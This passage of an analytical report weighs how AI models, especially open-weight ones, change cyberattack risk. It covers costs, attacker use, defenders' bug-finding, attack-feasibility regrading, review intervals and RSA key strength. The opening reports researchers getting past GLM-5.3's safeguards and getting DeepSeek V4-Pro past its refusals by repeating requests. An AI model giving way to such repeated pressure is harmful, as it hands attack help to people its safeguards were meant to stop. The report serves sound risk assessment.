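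Once a model's weights are public, its safeguards offer little protection, because users can remove them and the developer can't block users' accounts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64–100% of their tests. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also got past the refusals of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, usually just by repeating the request.

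Open-weight models can also be cheaper. A long run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model made less progress.

### What attackers are doing with it

It is harder to find out how many unskilled people are already using these models in real attacks. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. These discussions show interest, but they don't show how many of the hackers succeeded.

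Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attackers used AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks. He had not seen an increase in the use of zero-days. He thinks this is because opportunistic attackers don't do extra work unless they have to, and they can still get in through flaws that are years old. If he is right, companies that fix their old flaws will push these attackers towards new ones, at a time when AI models are making new ones easier to find.

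A wave of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed a month later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) treats it as the moment when the risks of AI in cybersecurity started to become real. But the number of disclosures is a poor measure of attacks, because it also rises when defenders search harder for flaws.

### The same tools for defenders

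Defenders have been searching much harder for flaws. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after they got access to Mythos Preview, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. They had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months. Across the software industry, organisations that Anthropic trusted with the model found more than 10,000 flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared.

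For years, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered it unrealistic to remove every exploitable flaw, so it tried to make exploits too expensive for most attackers. But in *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), Mozilla wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

A simple calculation shows why defenders have to find nearly all the flaws. Suppose that a program has 100, and an attacker's model has a 30% chance of finding each one. If the developers fix 95 of them, the attacker still has a

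1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

chance of finding at least one of the other five. If they fix 99, the chance is 30%. The attacker may do worse than this, because a flaw that the developers' model missed is probably difficult for a similar model to find. That advantage disappears if the attacker has a better model, or if the developers stop searching.

Repairing flaws takes longer than finding them. In the 2025 final of a DARPA contest, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws but repaired only 43, according to Jamf's *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers*. Somebody then has to install the repairs, which the blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, considers the hard part that remains. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* warns that hospitals and schools may struggle to keep up because they are frequent targets with few resources.

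Defenders can also interrupt an attack, which nobody did in AISI's or RAND's tests. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security software company Alias Robotics, reports that an automated defender that closed network ports and changed rules during the attack reduced attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%. A 55% success rate would still be a disaster for most organisations. But GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours to get through Zero Energy, so a security team that watches its network overnight has a reasonable chance to respond.

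### Regrading one route at a time

AI makes some attacks much easier and hardly changes others. Under ISO/SAE 21434, the search for an unknown flaw in the taxi company's server scored 30 points, including 17 for time and 6 for expertise. If a model can finish the search in a week and a reasonably skilled person can run it, time scores 1 and expertise scores 3. The total falls to 11, which raises the attack's feasibility from very low to high and its risk value from 2 to 5.

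The voltage glitch on a parked taxi scored 18. An AI model might guide a layman through it, which would lower the score to 15. But 14 of those points come from the equipment and the difficulty of working on someone else's car, so the attack's feasibility would stay at medium.

The table gives rough judgements for several routes, using RAND's grades of attacker.

| Route | Weakest likely attacker before AI agents | Weakest likely attacker now | What changed |
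|---|---|---|---|
| Known flaw without a ready-made tool | OC2 | OC1 | An agent writes and runs the tool |
| Flaw revealed by a new fix | OC3 | OC1 or OC2 | An exploit can cost about $1,000 |
| Hardened network that nobody watches | OC3 or OC4 | OC1 or OC2, once open-weight models catch up | A run costs a few hundred dollars |
| Bribing an employee | OC3 | OC3 | Little |
| Altering equipment on its way to the customer | OC4 | OC4 | Little |

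The last two rows show why an amateur with a good model still can't match an intelligence service. A model might have written much of Stuxnet's code, but Stuxnet's makers also needed a test plant and a way into Natanz. Volt Typhoon could wait five years inside a utility without making money from it. States can also use AI, so defenders can't assume that the gap between amateurs and states will close.

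Moving every attacker up a grade would therefore waste money on guards and shielded rooms. RAND's method for protecting model weights scores each attack route separately, so it allows more selective changes. If criminal gangs can now use a model to find zero-days in the software that limits outgoing data, the hardware limits required at RAND SL4 should move down to RAND SL3, while shielding against stray radio signals can stay at RAND SL4.

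A new grade soon goes out of date. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year,

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9,

so a yearly review like the NRC's would be too slow for attacks that depend on software skills. A review every three months would limit the growth between reviews to about 60%, and would fit inside even the shortest estimate of the open-weight lag. Bribery and physical break-ins change more slowly, so a yearly review is probably enough for them. A company should also review its grades whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears.

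For a controller that will run for 20 years, the same rate would give 51 doublings, far too many to be a useful forecast. Its designers should assume that any flaw in its software will eventually be within an amateur's reach. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 found a flaw in code written four decades earlier.

The safest protections for such a controller, such as a mechanical relief valve or a formally verified kernel like seL4, don't depend on the attacker's lack of skill. The designers also need a way to replace whatever may weaken with age, such as an encryption key. RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make a public number, and researchers measure progress in finding them by factoring a list of challenge numbers. According to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)*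 (2026), the record set in February 2020 lasted until 3 September 2026, when Eric Lu factored a 260-digit (862-bit) number.

In *New RSA number factored*, Cook calculates that an 862-bit RSA key has a security level of 74 bits, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The usual formula gives about 80 bits for a 1,024-bit key and 110 for a 2,048-bit key. Breaking a 1,024-bit key thus takes about 2⁶ = 64 times as much work as breaking the 862-bit key, the new record. A state could probably do that much computation. A 2,048-bit key takes about 2³⁰, or a billion, times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. A controller with a 1,024-bit key built permanently into its chip was a reasonable purchase in 2000, but its owner can now fix it only by replacing the chip. If the controller accepts new keys, its owner can switch to a longer one during the next maintenance shutdown.
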